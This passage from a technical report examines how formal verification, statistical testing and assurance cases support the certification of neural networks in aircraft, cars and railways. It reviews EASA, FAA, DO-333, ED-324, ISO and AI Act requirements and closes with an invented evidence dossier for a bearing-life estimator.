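Geng and colleagues covered up to 84% of the test images with patterns that a verifier could prove. That is a large improvement on 0%, but the last column of the table shows a weakness. If every input that matches the pattern for 1 provably gets the label 1, then a 7 that matches it is provably misread. Geng and colleagues show one such image and take it as a sign that the data can be imperfect. They may be right, but a person has to look at the image to decide, because the proof establishes only that the network gives every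 matching input the same label.

Such a region is also hard to translate into operating conditions. An engineer can't tell from a list of units whether the region includes digits written with a thick pen, let alone runways in fog. But the system can check each input as it arrives, since running the network already reveals which units are on. It could rely on the proof when the input matches a pattern and use a backup when it doesn't. Grese and Pasareanu suggest a similar use for DeepSafe's regions. The system would need the backup often, though, if 16% of the inputs match no pattern.

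### Why a failure used for training is no longer a test

Suppose a network fails on 12 of 10,000 test inputs. The developer adds those 12 to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the test, and it now passes on all 10,000. The network may have learned something general and now fail far less often, or it may have memorised the 12 answers and still fail on about 12 of every 10,000 new inputs. The repeated test can't distinguish between these cases because the network would pass in both.

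According to EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, correcting or augmenting the data after verification may invalidate the test set, and the developer may then need to create a new, independent one. But if a verifier finds a failure by searching the operational design domain (ODD), without using test results to guide the search, the developer can add that failure to the training set and the test set can remain independent.

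Training and test data can easily mix, as the Collins bearing benchmark shows. Its local properties are centred on windows from the test data, so any counterexample is a slightly altered copy of a test window. Retraining on it would give the network information about that window, even though the training and test sets would not share a point. It would be safer to centre the queries used for retraining on training data and keep the test windows for the final check.

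Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, withhold a set of verification data from the developers. The developers use their own test data, and the network is tested on the verification data only after they consider it fit for release. If it fails and the developers learn which inputs it failed on, the next version needs fresh verification data, which is expensive when the data come from flight tests.

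If a sound verifier proves that a retrained network satisfies a property over a whole region, the proof is valid even if training used counterexamples from that region. A network that had only memorised those counterexamples would still fail elsewhere in the region, so the verifier would not prove the property.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Let p be the probability that the network fails on a random *demand*, an occasion on which the system relies on its output. The probability of passing n independent demands is

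(1 − p)ⁿ.

After 10,000 demands without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that p, the probability of failure per demand, is at most about 3 in 10,000. If p were 3 in 10,000, the network would pass all 10,000 demands only about 5% of the time, since 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and if p were higher, it would do so even less often. For n demands, the 95% limit is about 3/n with no failures and about 4.7/n with one.

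Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in ten million demands takes about 30 million demands without a failure, and a claim of one in a billion takes about three billion. Testing has to start again after each retraining, because the earlier tests were run on a different network.

The demands also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 10,000 in less than six minutes, all showing the same runway in the same light, perhaps with the same raindrop on the lens. Those images may provide little more evidence than a single demand. Different kinds of demand also have to occur with the same frequencies as in real use, so 10,000 approaches without a failure in summer don't support a limit on the failure rate in winter.

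Tuning can invalidate the confidence calculation even if no test input enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks that each fail on 3 in 10,000 demands, and their failures are unrelated. Each network has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the developer keeps one that passed and reports its clean record, that record does not justify 95% confidence that the network fails less often than 3 in 10,000, because this selection procedure usually produces a clean record even when every network fails at that rate.

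The Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA bases its audits of learned systems on three requirements, set out in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025): a precise statistical definition of the domain in which the system will work, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The paper reports that common problems found in audits include leakage of test data into development and inadequate definitions of the domain.

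Developers can use learning theory to calculate limits on a model's error from its training performance and complexity. EASA finds that for large networks, these limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. The 3/n limit does not depend on the network's complexity, but it requires a large test set.

Proofs can reduce the number of tests. If a proof rules out all failures in a region that receives a share c of the demands, and the network fails on a share q of the others, then

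p = (1 − c)·q.

With c = 0.9 and 10,000 clean demands from outside the region, the limit on p is about 3 in 100,000. Testing alone would take 100,000 clean demands to reach the same limit. If the tests come from recorded flights, the developer still has to record about 100,000 demands to find 10,000 outside the region, but only those 10,000 need labels and checks. A simulator can generate them directly. Because c is estimated from operational data, the final limit should account for its uncertainty.

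### Why counterexamples do not add up to a failure rate

The original toy network breaks the requirement y ≤ 0.98 only when x₁ is above 0.98. If just one demand in 100,000 has such a high x₁, the network fails on at most one in 100,000. But if x₁ comes from a sensor that is stuck at its maximum of 1 in a tenth of demands, the network fails at least 10% of the time, because the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, whatever x₂ is. The verifier would return the same counterexample, (1, 0), in both cases.

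Counting more counterexamples would not help, because the failing strip contains infinitely many. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) distinguish *debug testing*, which looks for as many failures as possible, from *assessment testing*, which estimates how often the system will fail. A good debugging method is designed to find failures more often than users will encounter them.

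To connect the two, Dong and colleagues use an *operational profile*, a description of how likely each kind of input is in real use. They divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. For each cell they estimate the share of inputs that the network misclassifies, and then weight it:

failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of operational inputs in the cell) × (share misclassified in the cell)

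The following invented figures for a runway detector show the effect, with three broad conditions standing in for the cells:

| Condition | Share of operational inputs | Share misclassified | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 in 100,000 |
| Rain | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 in 100,000 |
| Low sun | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 10 in 100,000 |

The total operational failure rate is about 16 in 100,000. A search that sampled the three conditions equally would find failures in 3.4% of its tests, about 200 times the operational rate. Its results would still be useful if weighted by how often each condition occurs in operation. The table also shows that retraining should concentrate on low sun. Local evidence can be included in the calculation, since a proof that covers a whole cell sets that cell's misclassified share to zero.

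The operational profile is hard to get right because nobody has flown the new system long enough to know how often each condition occurs. If low sun accounts for 0.3% of operational inputs instead of 0.1%, the total more than doubles. Images also have too many small cells to test them all, so a developer can only sample them. An earlier version of the method, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021), therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate with a confidence level.

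Tools can calculate the failure rate of some networks directly. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called *model counting*. The developer translates the network into a C program, one tool turns the program into a logical formula, and another counts the inputs that satisfy the formula. The counts and an assumed distribution of inputs together give the probability that a property holds. Counting all failures is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one, so this method is unlikely to work for networks that verifiers cannot handle.

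Dong and colleagues argue that proving the complete absence of failures is neither necessary nor realistic, because every practical application accepts some risk. Their argument is reasonable for a failure rate averaged over all users, but failures that always affect the same people can go unnoticed in an average. For instance, aircraft steered using TaxiNet tended to leave the runway where a second runway crosses it. An airline based at an airport with such a crossing could have this problem on every flight, even if the average failure rate over all airports were low. In that case, a proof for the one dangerous region, if a verifier could produce it, would be more useful than a better average.

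### How the results fit into an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for writing an assurance case for a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument.

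The verification template lets developers support a requirement with tests, formal proof or both. Applied to the requirement that a collision avoidance network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing, it might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | How a reviewer could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal property expresses what the requirement means | Engineers' justification of every range | Find a dangerous encounter outside the ranges |
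| The network satisfies the property | A proof, preferably one that a separate program has checked | Find a counterexample or an error in the tool |
| The mathematical model matches the real network and its surroundings | Limits on rounding and sensor errors | Show that the aircraft's computer or sensors behave differently |
| The network meets the requirement in tests | Results on independent verification data | Find a failure |
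| The test data are sufficient for the intended use | A comparison of the data with the ODD | Name a realistic situation that is missing |
| The test equipment represents the aircraft | Comparisons between simulator and flight | Find a difference that affects the result |
| Verification was independent of development | Records of who had access to the data | Show that test data leaked |

The first claim is the weakest if the developer relies on the third ACAS Xu property, which covers only high speeds and distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The proof does not cover an intruder 2,500 feet ahead of a slower aircraft, although the plain-English statement does. The developer has to extend the proof to more regions, support the remaining cases with tests, or explain why they are not dangerous.

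A counterexample refutes the second claim for that version of the network, and the developer goes back to the requirements, the data or the training. The development log should record repaired failures, which help to justify the training process but don't show that the final network is correct. If the verifier times out, the developer must fill the gap in the argument by dividing the region more finely, running tests or adding a backup system.

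For the tests in this template, Paterson and colleagues want challenging verification data that over-represents realistic cases likely to cause problems. Such data helps find weaknesses, but 10,000 tests without a failure don't establish the 3-in-10,000 limit, because the inputs aren't distributed as they are in real use. To claim a failure rate, a developer must either test on a second set drawn from normal operation or weight the results by an operational profile.

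Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs in fog. Images pass through a fog model with one adjustable strength before reaching the network, and a tool called DeepCert looks for the strength at which recognition fails. In their illustrative graph, the network meets its requirement up to a strength of 0.5. If normal driving never involves fog that thick, the developer can argue that the robustness requirement is met. But the formal result covers only the signs in the verification set and fog that matches the model, so the argument also needs evidence about other signs and real fog. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that mathematically convenient robustness measures can fail to capture what matters for safety, and that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

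Agogino and colleagues list evidence that could support such an argument for aircraft. The list includes verification results and descriptions of the operating conditions, the requirements, the data, the measured performance and the architecture around the network. That architecture can include a filter that blocks inputs from outside the ODD, or a monitor that switches to a trusted backup when the network breaks a rule. They deliberately do not say how much evidence each level of risk requires, so a developer can't use the list as a checklist for approval.

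They also require the properties to be *realizable*, meaning that for every permitted input some output satisfies all of them. Suppose one property requires "strong right" whenever an intruder appears anywhere to the left or up to 5 degrees right of straight ahead, and another requires "strong left" whenever one appears anywhere to the right or up to 5 degrees left. Each is sensible for most encounters, but within 5 degrees of straight ahead no single advisory satisfies both. A retraining loop would never succeed, and its developer might blame the network. Checking the properties before training would reveal the conflict.

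### When nobody can write down all the properties

Agogino and colleagues also require the specification to be complete, meaning it must cover all necessary and relevant behaviour. This is the hardest condition to meet because developers use machine learning largely for tasks they cannot describe precisely, such as recognising a runway. Geng and colleagues argue that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier than programming a solution directly. If they are right, a complete specification is available only where machine learning is least necessary, as in ACAS Xu, whose original table already supplies the advisories.

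One reply is that safety needs less than a complete description of the task. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, but engineers can list the errors that would be dangerous. A hazard analysis might conclude that misreading one warning sign as another is tolerable while missing a stop sign is not. The properties then need to cover only the dangerous errors. This approach helps most when the inputs are physical quantities, as in collision avoidance. It helps less with images, because a property about missed stop signs still needs a description of which images contain one.

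The list of hazards can also be incomplete. Agogino and colleagues propose catching some omissions by checking that every requirement refers to at least one ODD parameter and that every parameter appears in at least one requirement. If the ODD of a bearing estimator includes temperature but no requirement mentions it, either the parameter is irrelevant or someone has forgotten a requirement. The check cannot find a hazard that is missing from both the requirements and the ODD, such as a kind of sensor fault nobody has thought of.

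Tests can cover some of what the properties omit, because a test needs only the correct answer for one input, not a general rule. They may reveal a failure that nobody thought to prohibit. But as the 3/n limit shows, a practical number of tests can't support a claim that the failure rate is very low.

The remaining option is to state the requirement for the whole system, as Boeing did for TaxiNet, and use a monitor to enforce it, whichever mistake by the network would have broken it. The monitor needs a reliable measurement of the aircraft's position that doesn't come from the same network, and it must act early enough for the backup to correct the path. Both are conventional engineering problems, but an aircraft that already has such a measurement may not need the network.

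## What evidence do certification authorities and standards accept?

Aviation law contains very little about how to verify software. European and American regulations require aircraft systems to work as intended and limit how likely dangerous failures may be, but they leave it to the developer to show that a design complies. A *means of compliance*, such as DO-178C, is a method that an authority accepts for showing this. DO-178C is optional, but a developer who uses another method has to convince the authority that it is equally good.

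Most of the material specific to neural networks in aircraft still consists of drafts and research reports. Drafts carry less weight because they may change, and research reports do not bind any authority.

### What DO-333 demands of a proof

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, is an accepted means of compliance in both Europe and the United States. The standards bodies RTCA (American) and EUROCAE (European) published it in 2011. It lets a developer use formal analysis in place of reviews and some tests. Airbus had already replaced unit tests, which check single functions, with proofs in some of the A380's software, so the approach had a record on conventional code. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory because a proof about code can't show that the hardware runs it properly.

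A network verifier meets some of the conditions:

| Condition in DO-333 | Does a network verifier meet it? |
|---|---|
| The notation has a precise mathematical meaning | Partly: the query language now has a formal grammar, but the ONNX file format leaves some operators vague |
| The method is sound, and the developer justifies this | Usually for exact arithmetic, rarely for the rounded arithmetic of the target computer |
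| The developer states and justifies every assumption | Yes, if the developer does the work |
| Someone checks that the formal property expresses the requirement | Feasible for distances and speeds, hard for images |
| The property survives translation into the code that runs | Only with separate evidence |
| The requirements are complete, and no code lacks a requirement | No |

The last condition replaces structural coverage. A developer who drops the tests also loses the coverage measurements that would have exposed unrequested behaviour, so DO-333 requires other evidence that the software has no such behaviour. This evidence is missing for a neural network because nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. A developer can still claim credit under DO-333 for the short loop of code that evaluates the network, but the behaviour stored in the weights needs a different set of objectives.

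### EASA's objectives for the trained model

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is the most detailed attempt at such a set. It is neither a rule nor an accepted means of compliance. EASA can apply it to a single project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle a question that the existing rules don't answer. EASA warns in the paper that following it does not guarantee approval. Each objective comes with an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is EASA's current idea of what would satisfy it.

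Objective LM-12 requires the developer to verify that the trained model is stable throughout the operational design domain (ODD) under ordinary disturbances in service, such as sensor noise. The checks must include normal cases, edge cases and singular points. Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. For LM-13, EASA wants three groups of test cases: edge cases inside the ODD, inputs from outside the ODD, and "adversarial" cases, which don't come from any requirement but might still disrupt the component.

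EASA discusses formal methods under LM-13. It calls them promising but says that, in the current state of research, they seem limited to local evaluations. Its example is the retraining loop, with a mixed-integer optimiser used to find the failing inputs. EASA does not say how strong the evidence would be if a verifier reported that a property holds.

The description "limited to local evaluations" was fair for the work on images, but it fits ACAS Xu less well because those properties cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed. The limitation would matter more for LM-12, which requires coverage of the entire ODD. Local robustness proofs are closely relevant to the sensor noise covered by LM-12, yet EASA doesn't mention formal methods there. A developer could reasonably offer these proofs as evidence for the points they cover, together with an argument about the inputs between those points.

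LM-11 complicates retraining. It calls for an analysis of how much the learning process depends on changes such as replaced data points, labelling errors or different random starting weights. Adding counterexamples is a deliberate change of this kind. If one retraining run produces a network that satisfies its properties, but a repeat with another random seed doesn't, the first result was partly luck. The proof about the first network still holds, but the developer can't claim that the process reliably produces networks that satisfy the properties.

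### Deciding when verification is complete

LM-16 requires the developer to confirm that the verification activities are complete. The procedures and results must be correct, and the developer must justify any discrepancies. Verification must also cover every requirement. For stability, it must cover the whole ODD, and for performance, EASA expects it to cover all pairs of ODD parameters.

A taxiing system might have five parameters: time of day, cloud, rain, position along the runway and distance from the centreline. If the developer divides each into four bands, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The parameters form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of bands, for a total of 160 pairwise combinations. One scene covers ten of these, and 16 well-chosen scenes can cover all 160.

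Covering every pair of bands would have been enough to catch the shadow problem in TaxiNet, which occurred only at a certain time of day under a clear sky. A failure that also required a particular stretch of runway would depend on three parameters, which have 64 combinations of bands. The 16 scenes include only 16 of these, so the developer would miss such a failure three times out of four. Even in a scene with the right bands, the network can pass by chance. A verifier's proof that a property holds over all 1,024 combinations would be far stronger evidence, but nobody can yet produce one for camera images.

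### Preserving the properties on the aircraft's computer

EASA expects more of formal methods after training than under objective LM-13, where it describes them only as promising. Objective IMP-06 requires the developer to check that converting the trained model into the inference model has not damaged its properties. The developer first lists the properties to preserve and the permitted difference in output. EASA then expects specific verification methods to be necessary, and gives formal methods as the example.

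The repaired toy network, whose output y must not exceed 0.98, shows what such a comparison can and can't establish. Storing its two weights of 0.98 as multiples of 1/64 turned them into 63/64, or about 0.9844, and brought back the failure at (1, 0). Since h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1, the two versions differ by at most

0.0044 × (h₁ + h₂) ≤ 0.0044.

With a tolerance of 0.005, the converted network passes the comparison on every input but still breaks the requirement. A property proved for the trained model holds for the converted network only when loosened by the tolerance, so the developer must prove y ≤ 0.975 before conversion to guarantee y ≤ 0.98 afterwards.

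Alternatively, the developer can verify all the inference model's properties directly on the target platform. The developer then does not need to meet IMP-07, which calls for an analysis of the differences between the training computer and the target. If an optimisation alters the model's behaviour, it no longer counts as implementation, and the developer has to return the change to the learning stage and verify it there.

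For the code and the electronics, EASA mostly relies on accepted guidance for conventional systems. Graphics processors and other AI accelerators will need separate guidance because their timing and order of execution can vary. Such variation could trigger failures in the sabotaged networks that failed only under one order of additions.

### What EASA has proposed since

EASA has since started to turn the concept paper into formal rules, publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The package contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to its full title in the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (Czech CAA, 2025). In June 2026 EASA published a draft of the concept paper's third issue, which it describes as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap (EASA, 2026).

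| | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A draft of formal regulatory material | A draft of technical guidance |
| Published | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Systems | Data-driven systems that assist people or work with them | Also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| Comments closed | March 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

The inclusion of reinforcement learning matters for networks like the Boeing collision avoidance planner, which the guidance for supervised learning did not cover. Advanced automation covers operations in which people intervene little or not at all in real time, and the user may be remote or absent.

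Neither document was in force by early autumn. On 10 September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had still not responded to the comments on the NPA. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had said to expect in 2026. According to EASA's explanation in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the first proposal creates a general framework for all of aviation, and the second will link that framework to the existing regulations for each field. Until then, a developer of aircraft equipment can use the general text to prepare, but has no adopted rule on how to apply it.

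### The joint industry standard

Authorities usually leave the technical detail to industry standards and then decide whether to accept them. For machine learning, the standard will be ED-324 (ARP6983 in the US). EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards organisation for aerospace and vehicles, have worked on it together since 2019.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. Its central unit is the *machine learning constituent*, a bounded set of models and the data processing they need. This unit sits between the system and its individual pieces of software and hardware, and conventional standards still apply at both of those levels.

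The draft stops at design assurance level C, so a developer can't use it if the hazard assessment demands level A or B. For airliners, this rules out nearly everything dangerous, since a catastrophic failure there leads to level A. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) points out that in many small general aviation aircraft the same failure may require only level C. The standard might therefore cover a network whose failure could destroy a light aircraft, but it would not cover the same network in an airliner.

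Under the draft, a deployed model counts as software and is either acceptable or not, "with or without Open Problem Reports". An open problem report records a known fault that remains in the product and the reasons why it is tolerable. A developer could presumably use one to record a confirmed counterexample that nobody has managed to repair, such as a wrong advisory in a situation that a backup system handles.

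The standard's publication has slipped at least once. SAE's first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE later gave the third quarter of 2026. None of the six news items listed on 30 September with Taylor (2026), in *NEWSblog September 2026*, is about the standard's publication, which weakly suggests that it missed this date too.

Authorities may take months to accept a standard after it is published. EUROCAE published its guidance on the endurance of electric and hybrid engines in early 2024, and EASA took about ten months to recognise it as a proposed means of compliance, which EUROCAE presents as a success. EASA has at least signalled interest in ED-324 by referring to the 2025 draft in the NPA. Developers who want to qualify a verifier will have to use the existing tool standard for longer, since EUROCAE does not expect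 the revision of its version of DO-330 until 2029.

### The American route

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no separate rulebook for neural networks. Applicants must satisfy the existing airworthiness regulations and agree with the FAA on how to show compliance for each project. The FAA can record its position on a new technical question in an *issue paper*. If a design has a novel feature that the regulations don't adequately cover, the FAA can also issue *special conditions*, which are binding for that design. An agreement for one aircraft doesn't automatically extend to the next, although applicants do cite earlier agreements as precedents.

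The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI in small steps, starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. This distinction matters for formal verification because proofs about a network would no longer apply if its weights changed in flight.

One alternative to DO-178C under study in the United States drops most of the prescribed activities and asks for an argument about three *Overarching Properties*. NASA's Michael Holloway explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), and the FAA published a report by GE on the approach in 2026. In simplified form, they are:

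- *Intent*: the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people actually want.
- *Correctness*: the implementation does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require does no unacceptable harm.

Intent, correctness and innocuity suit neural networks better than a demand for traceable code, because none of the three presupposes that people wrote the program. A verifier provides direct evidence of correctness. Katz and colleagues were repairing the intent when they found that their second ACAS Xu property was too strict. Innocuity is the most difficult to show, because a network has no separate part that an engineer could identify as unnecessary. The unit that Szász and colleagues hid in a digit classifier was harmful and served no requirement, yet all the verifiers in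 their test missed its hardest version. The GE report is research, so an applicant can't cite it as an accepted means of compliance.

### Has an authority approved a neural network for flight?

EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency was working on several certification projects and that an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports his remarks and adds that, for this certification, EASA was updating special conditions for large aeroplanes and that a continuous safety assessment would support the system in service.

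This was a forecast and doesn't establish that the approval went ahead. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still describes assistance to aircrews as an application that industry is exploring and names no approved system. But the paper is a general introduction, so it doesn't rule out an approval.

Durand and colleagues could prove little about their runway network, so if the detection system works from camera images, formal proofs are very unlikely to have been the main evidence for it. Such a system would have to rely mostly on tests, on the quality of its data and on the pilot or another system detecting what it missed.

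The ACAS Xu networks are no precedent, because the published aviation standards for ACAS X use the original tables of advice.

### Cars and railways

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. In Europe, an authority approves each vehicle type, and for automated driving it also examines the safety case. International standards are voluntary in both places, but carmakers and their suppliers write them into contracts.

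ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, assigns a safety integrity level from A to D. It recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. ISO 21448 covers a hazard more typical of neural networks, where nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A counterexample moves a situation from "unknown and hazardous" to "known and hazardous", and successful retraining makes it harmless. Unlike counterexamples or retraining, a proof can show that a whole region contains no unknown hazard of a certain kind.

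ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards and deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, design, verification, safety analysis and monitoring on the road, and the developer brings the results together in an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to justify the choice of verification methods, so a proof can count as evidence, but the document doesn't set how much testing it can replace.

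Railways have used proofs of software for decades, including for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998. EN 50128, for many years the European standard for railway signalling software, "highly recommends" formal proof at SIL 3 and 4, the two highest safety integrity levels. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why. EN 50716, which also covers software on board trains, replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

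This enthusiasm for proof doesn't transfer easily to neural networks. The Paris engineers refined a mathematical specification into code, with proofs at each step, but a neural network has no such chain of refinements. At every level from SIL 1 upwards, EN 50128 also advised against using AI to correct faults while the system is running.

The three industries handle doubts about a verification tool in different ways:

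| | Aviation | Cars | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | DO-330 | ISO 26262 | EN 50128 and its successor |
| What decides the effort | The tool's role and the software's level | The harm a tool error could do, and the chance of noticing it | Whether the tool can only miss errors or also introduce them |
| Category of a network verifier | Usually TQL-5, sometimes TQL-4 | From no qualification to the strictest confidence level | T2, for tools that can miss errors |
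| Category of a training program | None needed if the developer verifies the network | The same scale | T3, for tools whose output ends up in the product |

The car industry's rule gives developers the clearest incentive to use verifiers that produce checkable proofs. If a separate program checks every proof, the developer is very likely to notice when the verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, so the verifier needs no qualification. If the verifier gives only an answer and nobody checks it, it falls into the strictest class.

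### An international standard for robustness proofs, and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is about using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks and is not tied to one industry. It groups what a developer might prove under four criteria:

- *Stability*: a classifier's answer stays the same when its input varies over a given range.
- *Sensitivity*: a numerical output changes by no more than a given amount.
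- *Relevance*: the inputs that influence the output most are the ones that should.
- *Reachability*: a network that acts repeatedly in an environment reaches certain states or avoids them.

Collins Aerospace used "stability" for an estimator of remaining life, which the standard would class under "sensitivity". The standard gives developers and auditors a common method for choosing properties and reporting results. It doesn't specify how many proofs are enough for an aircraft or a train, and developers don't gain approval by following it.

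Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and take suitable measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Local robustness proofs and proofs that a network has no backdoor trigger of a certain kind would be relevant evidence, but the article doesn't prescribe a method.

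The Digital Omnibus, which amends the act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses on the act's list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Article 15 applies only indirectly to aircraft, cars and trains. The act leaves these products under their own safety laws and instructs the Commission to take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 gives this instruction for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as the response to the part of the act that contains Article 15. The article's requirements will therefore apply to aircraft developers through EASA specifications, from the date those specifications take effect.

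### A sample dossier

No authority has published a template for evidence from a retraining loop. The invented example below combines what a reviewer would look for, based on the documents above.

The component is the bearing estimator from the section on ForMuLA, now installed to warn pilots that a compressor may fail. The hazard assessment puts it at level C, within the scope of the ED-324 draft. From the growth g of a damage indicator, its first version calculates the remaining life in hours as

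R = 200 − 50·ReLU(g) + 80·ReLU(g − 1).

**Properties and hazards.** The dossier first gives the reason for each property, so that a reviewer can challenge the ranges before reading any proof.

| Hazard | Property |
|---|---|
| The crew relies on a bearing that is nearly worn out | P1: for g from 2 to 3, R is at most 120 |
| A bearing that deteriorates faster gets a longer estimate | P2: for g from 0 to 3, R never rises as g rises |
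| The estimate jumps about, and the crew learns to ignore it | P3: changing g by up to 0.1 moves R by at most 6 |

**Query log.** The log lists every query, including timeouts and failures. Each entry identifies the exact network file, the query file, the tool's version and settings, the computer, the running time and the answer. A log with only the final successes would hide how often the developer changed a property until it passed. In shortened form:

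| Version | Factor of the second unit | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Violated: R = 180 at g = 2 | Violated: R rises from 150 at g = 1 to 165 at g = 1.5 | Holds |
| 2 | 30 | Violated: R = 130 at g = 2 | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | 10 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Each counterexample gets its own page in the records. For the first one, the engineer notes that the target computer also returns 180 hours, that real bearings do reach g = 2, and that the training data contained no bearing with g above 0.9. The page also states what the developer did about the failure. The legitimate responses are to change the network, correct the requirement, add a constraint that excludes an impossible input, or leave the fault in place with an open problem report.

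The developer added records of bearings that wore out quickly for version 2 and again for version 3. The dossier identifies these records, their sources and who checked their labels. EASA's objective CM-01 requires version control and reproducibility, and its anticipated means of compliance covers the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data. With these and the random seed, a reviewer should be able to train version 3 again. To address LM-11, the developer repeats the training with several other seeds and reports how many of the resulting networks satisfy all three properties.

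**Results after retraining.** All the properties need new proofs for version 3, including P3, which never failed. The dossier also compares the ordinary accuracy of the three versions to check whether the repair made the estimates for normal bearings worse.

Suppose the developer proves that, after conversion, the inference model's output never differs from version 3's by more than 0.5 hours. P1 still holds, because version 3 reaches at most 110 hours in that region and the limit is 120. P3 also holds, because version 3 moves by at most 5 hours and each of the two outputs may shift by 0.5, for a total of 6, which is exactly the limit. P2 might not hold, because two nearly equal estimates could swap order. The proof guarantees only that R never rises by more than an hour. The developer has to verify P2 on the inference model itself, or explain why an hour doesn't matter and change the property.

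The final test uses bearings that played no part in training, tuning or choosing where to search for counterexamples. Suppose the network makes no dangerous overestimate on 300 of them. If those 300 resemble the bearings in service, we can say with 95% confidence that the network would dangerously overestimate at most about 1% of bearings. This calculation counts bearings rather than the thousands of time windows recorded from them, because windows from the same bearing are far from independent. The safety assessment has to state whether 1% is acceptable given what else protects the crew, such as a conventional vibration alarm.

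At level C the verifier needs tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5), so the dossier includes its results on networks with planted failures and the same kinds of layers as the estimator. The developer can omit these results if a qualified checker confirms every proof. EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the qualification effort should match the risk.

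EASA also suggests that authorities ask which evidence they can review directly and which needs an independent assessment. Here the authority can rerun any counterexample in seconds and recheck the proofs on its own computer. It would need an expert on bearings to assess the claim that three properties are enough.
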